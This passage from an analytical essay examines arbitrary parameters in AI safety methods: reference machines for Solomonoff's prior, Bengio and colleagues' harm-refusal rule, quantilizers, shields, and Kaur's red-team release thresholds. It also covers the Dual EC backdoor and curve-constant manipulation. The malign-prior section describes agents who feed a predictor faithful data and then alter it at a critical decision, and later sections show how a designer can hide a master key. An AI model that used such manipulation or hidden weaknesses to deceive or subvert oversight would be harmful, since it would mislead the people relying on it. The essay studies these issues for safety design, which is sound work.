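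Müller tried to avoid choosing a reference machine by weighting each machine according to how easily others can imitate it. His bad machine can imitate the ordinary one by adding a single bit, but the ordinary one needs a million bits to imitate the bad one. He therefore considered a random walk among universal machines, in which each machine reads random bits and turns into whichever machine those bits make it imitate. The walk should rarely reach unnatural machines, and the share of time it spends at each machine would be that machine's natural weight.

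The walk never settles into a stable distribution. Müller constructs a sequence of universal machines in which the probability of moving from each machine to the next approaches 1 so quickly that the walk may follow the sequence forever. He compares these machines to a computer virus because each one mostly simulates slightly altered copies of itself.

A second proof uses computable renamings of the outputs, such as swapping every 0 with a 1. Renaming the outputs of all the machines leaves the pattern of imitation unchanged, so the walk must give a string and its renamed version the same probability. But renamings can turn any string into infinitely many others. These strings would all have to share one probability, which must be zero because probabilities add up to at most 1. Duclaux and colleagues could remove the effect of numerical codes by treating "cooperate" and "defect" alike, but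 treating infinitely many strings alike leaves no probability for any of them.

Müller found smaller collections of machines for which the walk settles. But renaming the outputs turns any such collection into another that works just as well, so someone still has to choose one. The same ambiguity arises when we describe a physical object in bits. For a box of gas, we can list the particles' positions before their velocities or after them. Müller concludes that every attempt to eliminate the choice of machine must fail for this reason. His proof covers only methods that treat all namings alike, but a method that prefers one naming needs a reason for the preference.

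Averaging over all universal machines doesn't avoid the choice of reference machine, because choosing the weights is another way to choose a machine. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) takes a weighted mixture of the priors of all universal machines. It proves that each such mixture is the Solomonoff prior of some universal machine, and that every Solomonoff prior arises from some mixture.

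Stricter definitions of the reference machine don't reduce the choice either. Kolmogorov required only that a machine give the shortest possible programs up to a constant. Solomonoff required that it run any other machine's programs after a fixed prefix. Bauwens and colleagues show that, for the basic version of K, both definitions allow exactly the same complexity functions. They also review specific machines by Levin, Gregory Chaitin and John Tromp. Tromp's is very compact, with a universal program of 425 bits, but one standard inequality about K still has a constant of 1,876 on that machine.

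Mathematicians who need small constants can design a machine that provides them. Bauwens and colleagues reserve a ten-bit code for each operation that a proof uses, so each one adds at most ten bits to K. They can fit in a hundred operations this way. Keeping constants small is a good reason to choose a particular machine for a proof, but the same method also makes it easy for a designer to make a favoured hypothesis simple.

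### Whether the disagreement wears off

Many Bayesians would accept the choice of machine as harmless subjectivity. Sterkenburg describes an established view, going back to Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, that rational people must have coherent beliefs and update them properly, but may start from any prior. On this view, there is no single correct prior for Solomonoff's to be, and choosing a machine is like having any other initial opinion.

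Any two of Solomonoff's priors, suitably normalised, also give probability zero to exactly the same events, because each is at least a fixed fraction of the other. Most collections of priors lack this advantage. By a theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, two people who start from such priors and see the same data will almost surely converge in their predictions of all future data.

Neth argues that this defence fails for any predictor that someone could run. No computer can calculate K for every string, because some programs run forever and no general method identifies them all. Users therefore have to approximate, for example by stopping the search for short programs after a fixed time. Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that any predictor a computer can run, including these approximations, fails to learn some sequence that a computer can produce. Such a sequence can be built by calculating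 the predictor's probability of a 1 at each step, then writing down whichever bit is less likely.

Two approximations may fail on different sequences, and then nothing guarantees that they will ever agree. Suppose one treats every bit as a fair coin toss, and the other gives probability 1/2 to "all zeros" and 1/2 to fair coin tosses. After ten zeros, the first still gives the next bit a 50% chance of being zero, as it will after a million zeros. It gives probability zero to all the remaining bits being zeros, while the second gives this 99.9%, and the disagreement grows as more zeros appear.

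Neth claims only that the convergence theorem no longer rules out this kind of divergence, not that sensible approximations will diverge this way. One could admit only approximations that rule out the same sequences, but that would add an assumption about the world, and a universal prior was supposed to assume nothing beyond computability.

Solomonoff's theory of prediction makes a substantial assumption of effectiveness, roughly that a computable process produces the data. In *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg (2016) rejects the claim that the theory justifies preferring simple hypotheses, finding that it has "no such justificatory force". He thinks the theory's apparent preference for simplicity is better understood as this assumption of effectiveness.

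The defence is strongest when evidence is plentiful and mistakes do little harm. If a weather forecaster starts with an odd prior, a few years of forecasts will correct it. But under a dogmatic prior, an agent's own choices can prevent it from ever seeing the evidence that would correct the prior, so no amount of time would help.

### Hypotheses that contain agents

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, a post by Mark Xu, sets out Paul Christiano's argument that the universal prior may be dangerous even with an ordinary reference machine. Very short programs can simulate universes. Conway's Game of Life, for example, produces complex patterns on a grid from a few simple rules. Some of these simulated universes may contain intelligent beings with goals. If the beings realise that someone elsewhere makes decisions with the universal prior, they have a motive to influence its predictions.

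Suppose we use the prior to predict the bits from a camera. One program simulates our universe and outputs the camera's data. It has to specify the laws of physics and pick out this camera from everything else in the universe, which may take many bits. The beings could copy the camera's data to a place in their own universe that a short program can find, and could do so only for cameras on which important decisions depend. A second program, which simulates their universe and outputs the copy, might then be shorter than the first. Both would fit all the data so far, but if the first had 500 bits and the second had 480, the second would have about a million times as much weight. The beings could copy the data faithfully for years and then change one bit when an important decision depended on it.

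This is the same problem as with the two programs for the cart's brakes, except that here someone chooses when the error happens. The limit of K wrong guesses still holds, but one of those guesses can be seriously harmful.

*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* objects that no program can compute the universal prior, so beings inside a program can't use it exactly or simulate anyone who does. But anyone outside would also have to use an approximation, and the beings might be able to predict what that approximation does. They would still have to guess which universal machine the user had chosen, since that determines whether the program for their own universe is short.

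Another reply is that the beings can't know which place in their universe a program reads its output from. If their guesses are no better than the prior itself, most of their effort goes to places that no short program reads. Christiano's defenders answer that the beings only need to cover the places that are easiest to specify. The dispute depends on the difference in length between two programs that nobody can write, and changing the machine could alter that difference by more than the 20 bits in the example.

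*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* explains a more basic doubt. If the universal prior is the right way to reason, and it gives a high probability to our living in a simulation that someone may interfere with, then we should believe that too, and there is no attack. The post's author later gave up this view in part. A commenter on the post suspects that the problem is more about decision theory than about what to believe. An agent could expect interference and still refuse to do what the simulators want, which would give them less reason to interfere.

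The commenter also prefers a version of the prior limited to programs with a bounded running time, which still has an error bound and is roughly invariant between machines. A low enough limit would exclude programs that have to simulate a civilisation. It would also exclude honest programs that run slowly, and the designer would have another cutoff to choose.

### Guarding against a whole set of priors

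If no single prior deserves trust, a system can use robust Bayesian analysis, which means keeping several priors and acting only on conclusions that all of them support. After one brake failure, a prior of 10% for "worn brakes" led to the cart's withdrawal and a prior of 1% did not. A cautious owner who keeps every prior in that range, and withdraws the cart as soon as any posterior reaches 50%, would withdraw it. The decision no longer depends on choosing between 1% and 10%, but it does depend on the upper end of the range. If that were 50%, the owner would withdraw the cart before its first trip.

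Including every prior doesn't solve the problem of choosing one. For example, if worn brakes fail 20 times as often as sound ones, a failure multiplies the odds that the brakes are worn by 20. If the set of priors contains all odds greater than zero, multiplying each by 20 gives the same set. The posteriors still run from almost 0% to almost 100%, however much evidence arrives.

Hutter credits Peter Walley with using sets of priors where no single one was acceptable. Walley's example was a bag of marbles in unknown colours. If b of the n marbles drawn so far are black, his method gives a range of probabilities that the next one will be black:

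from b/(n + s) to (b + s)/(n + s).

With s = 2 and 8 black marbles out of 10, the range is 67% to 83%. With 800 out of 1,000, it narrows to about 79.8% to 80.0%. The designer no longer has to guess the proportion of black marbles or the number of colours, but must choose s, which controls how fast the range narrows. Doubling s roughly doubles the width of the range, but the width still shrinks towards zero as more marbles are drawn.

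The set of all universal machines has the same defect as the set of all odds, because whatever has happened so far, the next bit is almost certainly a 0 under some machine and almost certainly a 1 under another. The designer could instead admit only machines with translators of at most c bits to and from a reference machine. Switching from the reference machine to an admitted one then changes the probability of any sequence by a factor of at most 2ᶜ. The probability of harm given the past is a ratio of two such probabilities, so it can grow by a factor of at most 2²ᶜ. With c = 10, that factor is about a million, so to keep the risk below 1% on every admitted machine, the estimate on the reference machine would have to be below about one in a hundred million. With c = 1,000, no realistic estimate could be low enough. The designer therefore has to choose both a reference machine and a value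 of c.

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory in which each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions. It uses sets because the real world is usually too complicated for an agent to model exactly. A hypothesis might specify how a cart brakes and leave the weather completely open. The agent picks the policy with the best worst case within the set. This protects it against whatever the hypothesis leaves open, but an agent with several such hypotheses still needs a prior to weigh them.

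Whether a set of priors is less arbitrary than a single prior depends on what the designer knows. Maintenance records might show that between 1% and 10% of carts have worn brakes, and moving the upper end to 11% would not change when the owner withdraws the cart. Nobody has such records for universal machines. The closest substitute is the success of physics, whose laws are short in ordinary mathematical notation. That is a reason to prefer machines on which these laws have short programs, but it doesn't determine how large c should be.

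## Probability thresholds in rules for refusing dangerous actions

A cautious system can start with one prior, work out which hypotheses are still plausible after the evidence, and refuse an action if any of them makes the action too dangerous. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proves a guarantee for a rule of this kind. The guarantee has three free parameters: a plausibility cutoff α, a harm threshold C and a confidence parameter δ.

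The rule can be compared to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct view of the world, though nobody knows which one. A majority vote goes wrong whenever that person is in the minority. If the committee instead adopts its members' highest estimate of harm, its estimate is never below the correct one.

### Checking every plausible hypothesis

Suppose a cart is about to take a steep route. The hypothesis "sound brakes" has a posterior of 90% and implies a 1% chance of an accident, "worn brakes" has 9.9% and implies 20%, and "cracked axle" has 0.1% and implies 90%. The posterior-weighted average chance of an accident is about 3%, so a rule that compared this average with a threshold of C = 5% would allow the trip.

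The committee rule takes the highest figure among the hypotheses that pass the cutoff. With α = 0.05, "worn brakes" passes and "cracked axle" does not, so the figure is 20% and the rule refuses. With α = 0.5, only "sound brakes" passes and the cart goes. With α = 0.0005, all three pass and the figure is 90%. (To be exact, the system ranks the hypotheses by posterior, and one passes if it has at least α times the combined posterior of itself and those ranked above it. Anything with a posterior of α or more therefore passes.)

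The theorem requires α to be less than δ times the prior weight of the true hypothesis. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest figure is at least the true probability of harm for every action at all times, so every action the rule allows has a true probability of harm of at most C.

To see where the condition comes from, suppose the brakes really are worn and "worn" has a prior of 10%. Consider 1 divided by the posterior of "worn", which starts at 10. The brakes fail at the next stop with probability 0.2, which raises the posterior to 69% and lowers its reciprocal to 1.45. They hold with probability 0.8, which lowers the posterior to 8.2% and raises the reciprocal to 12.14. The expected reciprocal is 0.2 × 1.45 + 0.8 × 12.14, or about 10, which is where it started. The rest of the argument is short:

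1. The same calculation works for any set of hypotheses and any kind of evidence. The expected reciprocal of the true hypothesis's posterior never rises.
2. By an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939, a positive quantity with this property has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a share price. If the expected price never rises, but the price had more than a 5% chance of going up twentyfold, an investor could buy, wait for the rise and expect a profit.
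3. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the truth never falls below δ times its prior. For the worn brakes and δ = 0.05, it stays above 0.5%.
4. If α is lower than that, the true hypothesis always passes the cutoff, and the highest figure is at least as high as the true one.

This limit on the posterior can't be improved much in general. Suppose the true hypothesis has a prior of 1% and assigns a 5% probability to a particular first observation, while its only rival assigns that observation a probability of 100%. If the two hypotheses make the same predictions afterwards, there is a 5% chance that the true hypothesis's posterior immediately drops to about 0.05% and stays there forever.

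In Bengio and colleagues' experiment, the system starts with 1,024 equally likely hypotheses. With δ = 0.05, α must be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. The system may therefore drop a hypothesis only after the evidence has cut its weight to about a twentieth of its starting value.

Once the designer has chosen δ and the prior, the choice of α is mostly not arbitrary. Every value below the limit keeps the guarantee, and very low values only add caution, so the sensible choice is just under the limit. But the limit depends on the prior weight of the true hypothesis. That weight is 1/1,024 if the prior is uniform over 1,024 hypotheses, but nobody can calculate it for Solomonoff's prior, where it also changes with the universal machine. A designer who sets α to 0.001 and δ to 0.05 is in effect claiming that the true hypothesis had a prior weight of more than 2%.

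Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound without α, but it still depends on the unknown prior weight of the truth. The bound is the largest product of a hypothesis's posterior and the probability of harm it predicts, divided by δ times that prior weight. In the experiment, this makes the bound 20,480 times the largest product. A hypothesis with a posterior of one in ten thousand that predicts certain harm would put the bound at about 2, which is useless as a limit on a probability.

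A third result needs neither α nor δ, but it applies only to independent observations from a fixed source, which an agent doesn't get if its own choices affect what it sees. After enough observations, the true hypothesis has a higher posterior than any other. The hypothesis with the largest product of posterior and predicted harm must then predict at least as much harm as the true one, since its posterior is no higher. The theorem doesn't specify how many observations are enough.

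### The exploding bandit

The experiment uses a slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has a visible list of ten 0s and 1s, and the machine has a hidden list of the same kind, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 hypotheses about the hidden list. An arm's average payment is the number of places where its list and the hidden list both have a 1, and single payments vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1. The machine explodes if a payment exceeds a limit of about 4.1. The agent prefers arms it expects to pay well, so its goal conflicts with safety. An episode lasts at most 25 pulls and ends early if the machine explodes or the rule refuses every arm.

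Over 10,000 episodes, the results depended strongly on α. When α was close to 1, the rule rarely refused and the machine often exploded. The extra risk increased the reward up to a point, but at C = 0.1 the early explosions began to reduce it. When α was close to 0, the rule refused almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward, even with a larger C. Values in between did about as well as comparing the average probability of harm with C.

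The values of α that the theorem covers are very restrictive here. When α is below 0.00005, all 1,024 hypotheses pass at the start, including a hidden list of ten 1s. Under that hypothesis, an arm with three 1s gives an average reward of 3, with about a 13% chance of a reward above 4.1. At C = 0.1, the rule therefore allows only arms with at most two 1s, or about one arm in 18. In more than half of episodes, no arm qualifies and the episode ends before the first pull.

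A designer might respond by raising α until the agent becomes useful and then checking safety by experiment. Bengio and colleagues measured how often the rule's figure was at least as high as the true probability of harm, and for larger α this happened far more often than the theorem guarantees. But among actions with a true probability of harm of 0.5, a large α usually gave too low a figure. The good overall result came from less dangerous actions, so a designer who used it to tune α would weaken the rule for more dangerous ones, where it matters most.

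The threshold C causes a separate problem, which appeared even in a version of the rule that knew the hidden list. With a small C, this version almost eliminated explosions, but at C = 0.1 the machine often exploded. Bengio and colleagues note that a risk of 0.1 on every pull gives a total risk of 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 0.93, over 25 pulls. To keep the risk for the whole episode at 5%, C would have to be about 0.002.

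The total risk over n actions is at most δ + nC, because the guarantee may fail with probability δ. With δ = 0.05, the total could reach 5% even if C were zero. A designer who wants at most 1% over 25 actions could set δ to 0.005 and C to 0.0002, or δ to 0.009 and C to 0.00004. How the designer divides the 1% matters little, but in choosing 1% and 25 actions, the designer is judging how much risk is acceptable and claiming how long the system will run.

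### When no hypothesis is true

If the true hypothesis has no prior weight, α would have to be less than zero, so no setting satisfies the theorem. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a fair coin and a system that considers only two hypotheses, both of which say the coin is biased. Suppose one says it lands heads 60% of the time and the other 40%, and that heads causes harm. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 60% hypothesis by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. The number of heads minus the number of tails rises and falls without settling, so the system repeatedly becomes almost certain of each hypothesis.

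When there have been 12 more tails than heads, the odds favour the 40% coin by about 130 to 1. With α = 0.05, the system then checks only that hypothesis. If C is 0.45, it allows the next toss, although the true chance of harm is 50%.

The error is small here because both hypotheses are close to the truth, but it can be much larger. If a poisonous chemical is harmless under every hypothesis, the rule will allow it whatever the values of α and C. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem. They hope to find bounds that need only a partial explanation of the data, much as people can imagine what could go wrong without a complete explanation of the world.

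Evidence may also never raise the weight of a true hypothesis relative to a false one, even if the true one has some prior weight. Suppose the true hypothesis is about whether harm occurs, and its rival is about whether the system's sensors record harm. While the sensors work, both make the same predictions, so the evidence doesn't change the ratio of their weights. If the true hypothesis starts with a hundredth of its rival's weight, α = 0.05 excludes it however much of this evidence arrives. A small enough α keeps both. If the true hypothesis counts tampering with the sensors as harm, the system can then avoid tampering even the first time. This is a good reason to set α low, though a low α also makes the system less useful.

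### Sampling from trusted behaviour

A designer who cannot list the ways an action might do harm may still have a record of acceptable behaviour. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the quantilizer, Jessica Taylor's proposal for using such a record. A quantilizer ranks actions by a score and picks at random from the top fraction q of a trusted distribution. That distribution could be the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely each is.

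Suppose a depot manager uses 1,000 delivery plans equally often. One of them causes €10,000 of damage that the scoring formula leaves out, so the hidden cost averages €10 per delivery. A program that maximises the score may choose the damaging plan every time, at €10,000 per delivery. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from the 100 plans with the highest scores. In the worst case, the damaging plan is one of them and the hidden cost averages €100 per delivery. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer picks from the top 10 plans, and the worst-case average rises to €1,000.

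A quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. As Carey (2019) restates in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, this is because the quantilizer never takes an action more than 1/q times as often as the trusted distribution does. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on cost achieves a higher expected score.

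The bound holds for every q, but a tenfold increase in loss is tolerable only if the original loss was small. *Embedded Agency* (2019) asks how anyone would estimate that loss or choose an acceptable risk. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) leaves open whether an agent could adapt the threshold through experience instead of keeping it fixed.

If the designer knows an upper limit, k, on the average hidden cost of the trusted distribution, they can calculate the best q. The guaranteed value of a quantilizer is the average score of the top fraction q, minus k/q. Suppose the manager's plans have scores spread evenly from €0 to €100 and k is €2. The guaranteed value is 100 − 50q − 2/q, which is highest at q = 0.2, where it is €80. Copying the manager (q = 1) guarantees €48, while q = 0.01 guarantees only that the average loss is at most about €100. If k were €8, the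 best q would be 0.4, which guarantees €60, while keeping q at 0.2 would guarantee €50.

The arbitrary choice is then k, the average of costs that nobody thought to include in the score. The post *When to use quantilization* gives a reason to expect a small k: people may forget to mention some possible failures, but they are unlikely to leave out mistakes they often make themselves.

The distribution needs as much care as q. If a reckless trainee made 1% of the recorded choices, and those choices have the highest scores, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will copy only the trainee.

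The bound also assumes the hidden effects are costs. Suppose one plan does €1 million of hidden damage and another brings €1 million of hidden benefit. The two cancel out over all 1,000 plans, so k is 0. But if the top 100 plans include only the damaging one, the quantilizer loses €10,000 per delivery on average. Carey proves that copying the distribution exactly is the only strategy with a guarantee when hidden effects have no limit in either direction. If only the damage is limited, either copying or maximising has a better guarantee than any strategy in between.

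Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. On all three, they did better than programs trained to maximise the score. On a task that rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did much better than a program that copied human players, but quantilizers with a larger q did not. On the other two tasks, a car between hills and a pinball game, quantilizers did somewhat worse than the copying program. Only the pinball game met the conditions of the guarantee, so the theory was a poor guide to where quantilizers would help.

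Repeated choices weaken the guarantee most. Suppose some damage requires ten particular choices in a row, and the manager makes each with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The manager causes the damage once in ten billion sequences on average. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 can make each choice up to ten times as likely, so it could make all ten with certainty if they have high scores. If it ranks whole ten-step plans instead, the risk is at most one in a billion, but the designer needs a trusted distribution over whole plans.

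MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions by treating the hidden cost as an unknown penalty in the reward. The paper generalises an earlier approach to repeated games, which assumed, roughly, that the cost of one round does not depend on the others. That assumption fails when damage requires ten particular rounds in a row.

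### Relative and absolute limits

The same probability threshold can set different requirements depending on how it is defined. Shields, which replace an untrusted controller's unsafe actions, often use a threshold λ on the probability of avoiding danger. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) compares two definitions, both based on the probability of staying safe if the agent takes the proposed action and then behaves as safely as possible. An absolute threshold requires this probability to be at least λ, while a relative threshold requires it to be at least λ times the highest probability that any action offers.

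Suppose λ is 0.6 and the best available action has a 0.75 chance of avoiding a collision. The absolute limit allows any action with at least a 0.6 chance of avoiding a collision, so the risk can be as high as 40%. The relative limit allows any action with at least a 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 chance, so the risk can be as high as 55%. The two limits are equal only when some action is completely safe.

The relative limit is therefore most lenient when the situation is already dangerous. The absolute limit is stricter there, but if even the best action has only a 0.5 chance of being safe, it rules out every action. The designer then needs another rule, such as taking the safest action available. The threshold C in Bengio and colleagues' rule is also an absolute limit. In their slot machine example, play can stop when the rule rejects every arm, but a car in the middle of a junction may have no safe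 way to stop.

Neither definition limits the risk of a whole journey. Cano Córdoba shows this with an agent that can either leave a dangerous place or stay there. Suppose leaving carries a 1% risk of a crash and ends the danger, while staying carries a 10% risk and leaves the agent with the same choice again. The agent's best chance of avoiding a crash is 0.99, if it leaves immediately. If it stays once and then leaves, the chance is 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891, which is 0.9 times the best. A relative limit of 0.9 or an absolute limit of 0.89 therefore allows the agent to stay each time it faces the choice.

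The shield makes the same calculation at the next step and again allows the agent to stay. An agent that always stays has a 93% chance of crashing within 25 steps and will crash eventually. Each calculation is based on the assumption that the agent is about to behave as safely as possible, which it never does. Raising λ slightly would stop this agent, but Cano Córdoba proves that for any λ below 1 there are cases where the chance of staying safe is arbitrarily close to zero. A failure budget for the whole run, like the one in Feng and colleagues' shield, addresses the accumulated risk directly.

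### Deriving a threshold from losses

Some thresholds follow from the stakes. If a delivery is worth €10 and an accident would cost €10,000, the delivery is worth making only if the chance of an accident is below about one in a thousand, which gives a value for C. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same idea to red-teaming, in which testers try to make an AI model produce harmful answers, and to the question of how many prompts must pass without a harmful answer before a company may release the model.

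Kaur compares two hypotheses. Under one, the model gives a harmful answer to a proportion p of prompts, which is too many. Under the other, the proportion is rp, which is acceptable. Kaur sets r to 0.5 because safety reports most often claim to have halved the rate of harm. If n independent prompts produce no harmful answers, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by

((1 − p)/(1 − rp))ⁿ.

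This factor must be no larger than a threshold τ. Let L be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of needlessly delaying a safe one, and let O₀ be the odds before the test that the model is unsafe. Releasing the model has the lower expected cost if the odds after the test are at most 1/L. Those odds are O₀ times the factor, so

τ = 1/(L × O₀).

Kaur says the threshold, τ, is therefore "not arbitrarily chosen by hand". If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as a delay, and the odds are even, τ is 0.01. The tester then needs 915 prompts to favour a harm rate of 0.5% over 1% by the required factor, 9,204 for 0.05% over 0.1%, and 92,097 for 0.005% over 0.01%. The largest of the eight test sets Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts.

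The derivation replaces one free parameter with several others. Changing them one at a time shows which ones matter:

| Change to the case with L = 100, O₀ = 1, p = 1% and r = 0.5 | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| None | 915 |
| L = 1,000 | 1,372 |
| O₀ = 0.1 | 458 |
| r = 0.1 | 509 |
| r = 0.9 | 4,562 |
| p = 0.1% | 9,204 |

Kaur's formula handles L and O₀ explicitly, and both have a fairly small effect on the number of prompts, which depends on their logarithms. People whose estimates of the harm from a disaster differ tenfold would still ask for similar tests. The exception is a very low O₀. At L = 100, someone who starts with odds of 1 to 100 gets τ = 1 and needs no test.

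The harm rates have a much larger effect, and the loss ratio does not determine them. With p = 1% and r = 0.5, the "acceptable" model still gives 5,000 harmful answers per million prompts like those in the test. Whether that is acceptable is a value judgement that depends on what the answers can do. Halving is only a convention in published reports, so half the unsafe rate is not necessarily safe.

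Testers also choose how to score answers, and a stricter rule counts more answers as harmful, which changes p. The prompts may also not be independent. If they come in families of 25 variations on a template, and answers within a family have a correlation of 0.1, a standard correction divides the number of prompts by 3.4, so 915 prompts would count as about 269 independent ones. Kaur also sets a practical limit of 100,000 prompts, which is enough to favour 0.005% over 0.01% but not 0.0005% over 0.001%.

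Most of the arbitrariness has therefore moved from τ to the numbers used to calculate it. This is still an improvement, because people can give reasons for L or p that they could not give for 0.01 on its own. Kaur's template for reporting such tests also includes L and O₀, so readers who disagree with either value can recalculate the threshold.

### Priors that err on purpose

When one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, a designer can start with beliefs that are deliberately wrong in the safer direction. *Safe Learning of Adaptive Control Policies for Remote Patient Monitoring* (Tamizholi, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) does this for patients at home whose health varies from 0, the critical level, to some maximum. Ordinary monitoring is cheap and unobtrusive, while intensive monitoring makes improvement more likely but burdens the patient. The best policy is to monitor intensively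 whenever a patient's health is at or below a certain level. That level depends on how well each kind of monitoring works and how burdensome intensive monitoring is, which the system has to learn while it treats people.

The system starts with estimates that favour intensive monitoring and treats them as if they came from n₀ earlier observations. Suppose intensive monitoring leads to improvement 60% of the time, but the prior estimate is 90%. After 100 real observations with 60 improvements, the estimate is 75% if n₀ is 100 and about 87% if n₀ is 1,000, so a larger n₀ makes the system slower to relax monitoring.

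Tamizholi and colleagues prove that if n₀ is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ the system never uses a level below the best one. It is enough that

n₀ ≥ σ² ln(4/δ) / (2ε(Δ + ε)).

σ² measures the noise in the observations. Δ is the amount by which every prior estimate errs in the cautious direction. ε is an amount by which the estimates can be wrong without changing the best level. With σ² = 0.25, Δ = 0.1, ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, n₀ must be at least 229. Making δ ten times smaller raises this only to 349, but halving ε raises it to 498.

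The designer can choose δ freely, but Δ and ε depend on the facts the system is meant to learn. Nobody can confirm in advance that every estimate is off by at least Δ. Tamizholi and colleagues recommend assuming that intensive monitoring works far better than ordinary monitoring and costs about the same. This assumption makes a large enough bias likely but does not prove that it exists.

In their simulations, the best level was 12 and the system started at 16. They counted the runs, out of 100 for each n₀, in which the level fell too low at least once:

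| n₀ | Below 12 | Below 11 | Below 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82 | 38 | 8 |
| 100 | 50 | 1 | 0 |
| 200 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 500 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

There is a clear reason to prefer 1,000 to 10, but these results give no reason to prefer 1,000 to 1,100. If the value is too large, patients spend longer than necessary under intensive monitoring, but this drawback is temporary. Tamizholi and colleagues prove that under their assumptions the system eventually settles on the best level for any finite n₀. Unlike AIXI with a dogmatic prior, this system keeps collecting evidence about both options, because it sometimes moves an extreme level back towards the middle.

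The method depends on knowing which direction is safe to err in. Tamizholi and colleagues assume that more monitoring never makes patients worse, so a designer who is unsure can always choose more of it. An agent that can take many kinds of action may have no such safe direction. For example, a prior that exaggerates the danger of acting would make a medical robot safer around healthy people but more dangerous to someone who needs urgent help.

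## Who sets the value and who can exploit it

Tamizholi and colleagues biased their prior to protect patients, but others who set a free parameter may have different aims. A designer acting in bad faith can choose a value with a hidden weakness, and an analyst can keep adjusting a value until the result looks good. Someone who didn't set the value can also exploit it by learning where the limit is and staying just inside it.

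### A random-number generator with a possible master key

Encryption software needs random numbers for its secret keys. A computer usually collects a little physical randomness and uses a pseudorandom generator to stretch it into a long series of numbers. Anyone who learns the generator's internal state can predict the numbers that follow, including the keys. In June 2006 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standardised a generator, Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC), which the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied.

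Dual EC contains two constants, P and Q, which are points on an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding any two of them to get a third. Adding Q to itself s times gives sQ. This is easy to calculate, but nobody has published a practical way to work back from Q and sQ to s. When the internal state is s, the generator outputs most of the x-coordinate of sQ and uses the x-coordinate of sP as its next state.

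Some number d satisfies P = dQ. Anyone who knows d can turn an output into the next state, because

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP.

Ordinary numbers can stand in for the points. Suppose Q is 7, P is 21 and the state is 5, so d is 3. The output is 5 × 7 = 35. Tripling it gives the next state, 5 × 21 = 105. Anyone could find d in this example by dividing 21 by 7. The equivalent division is impractical on the curve, but a designer who made one point by multiplying the other can easily work out d. The generator withholds 16 bits of each output, so an attacker also has to try up to 65,536 possibilities, which takes a computer very little time.

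*Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reports that in October 2004 John Kelsey of NIST asked Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a workshop, where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key. He added that the NSA had blocked a more transparent way of generating Q and had forbidden him to discuss the alternative in public. In August 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, publicly explained how someone who knew the secret number d could predict the output. NIST kept Dual EC in the standard, saying it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers.

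In September 2013, the *New York Times* reported that classified NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. That December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million to make Dual EC the preferred generator in its software library.

The real d is not public, so the case against the NSA rests on documents rather than a demonstration with the original constants. To test whether such a key would work in practice, Bernstein and colleagues put their own P and Q, with a d they knew, into four software libraries. They then recovered the generator's state from the data a web server sends when setting up an encrypted connection. This took less than three seconds for one of RSA's two libraries and about an hour for the other.

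P and Q looked arbitrary to users, who had no reason to prefer this Q to another, but the designer may have had a reason they could not see. Testing Q could not have settled the matter, because the same point is harmless if nobody knows d and disastrous if an eavesdropper does. Whoever chooses a universal machine can similarly build in a dogmatic prior.

### Constants with nothing up the sleeve

Designers often answer such suspicions by deriving their constants from numbers like π or √2. Cryptographers call these constants "nothing-up-my-sleeve numbers". Nobody can change the digits of π, so the designer appears to have no freedom in choosing the constants.

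The designer still has to decide which famous number to use and how to turn its digits into a constant. Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2015) counted the options in *How to manipulate curve standards*. They imagined an official who chooses an elliptic curve for everyone to use and secretly knows of a flaw in a small proportion of the curves that pass all public tests. They represented the flaw with a harmless marker, the characters BADA55 somewhere in one of the curve's coefficients. About one curve in 136,000 contains these characters by chance.

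They then wrote a program that combined the following choices:

- about 34 starting numbers (17 constants, including π, e and cos(1), and most of their reciprocals)
- about 3 ways to extract the digits
- 10 hash functions, which scramble the digits
- 9 ways to attach a counter, which lets the procedure try again if a curve fails the public tests
- 6 input lengths, each with 2 ways of ordering the bytes
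- 8 ways to derive one coefficient's starting digits from the other's

Multiplying these gives about 880,000 procedures, close to the 2²⁰ (about a million) that Bernstein and colleagues report. Several produced the marker. One of them starts from cos(1), uses a current standard hash function and a 32-bit counter, and does not look suspicious. The researchers estimate that a designer who also varied features such as the type of curve could choose from more than a billion procedures.

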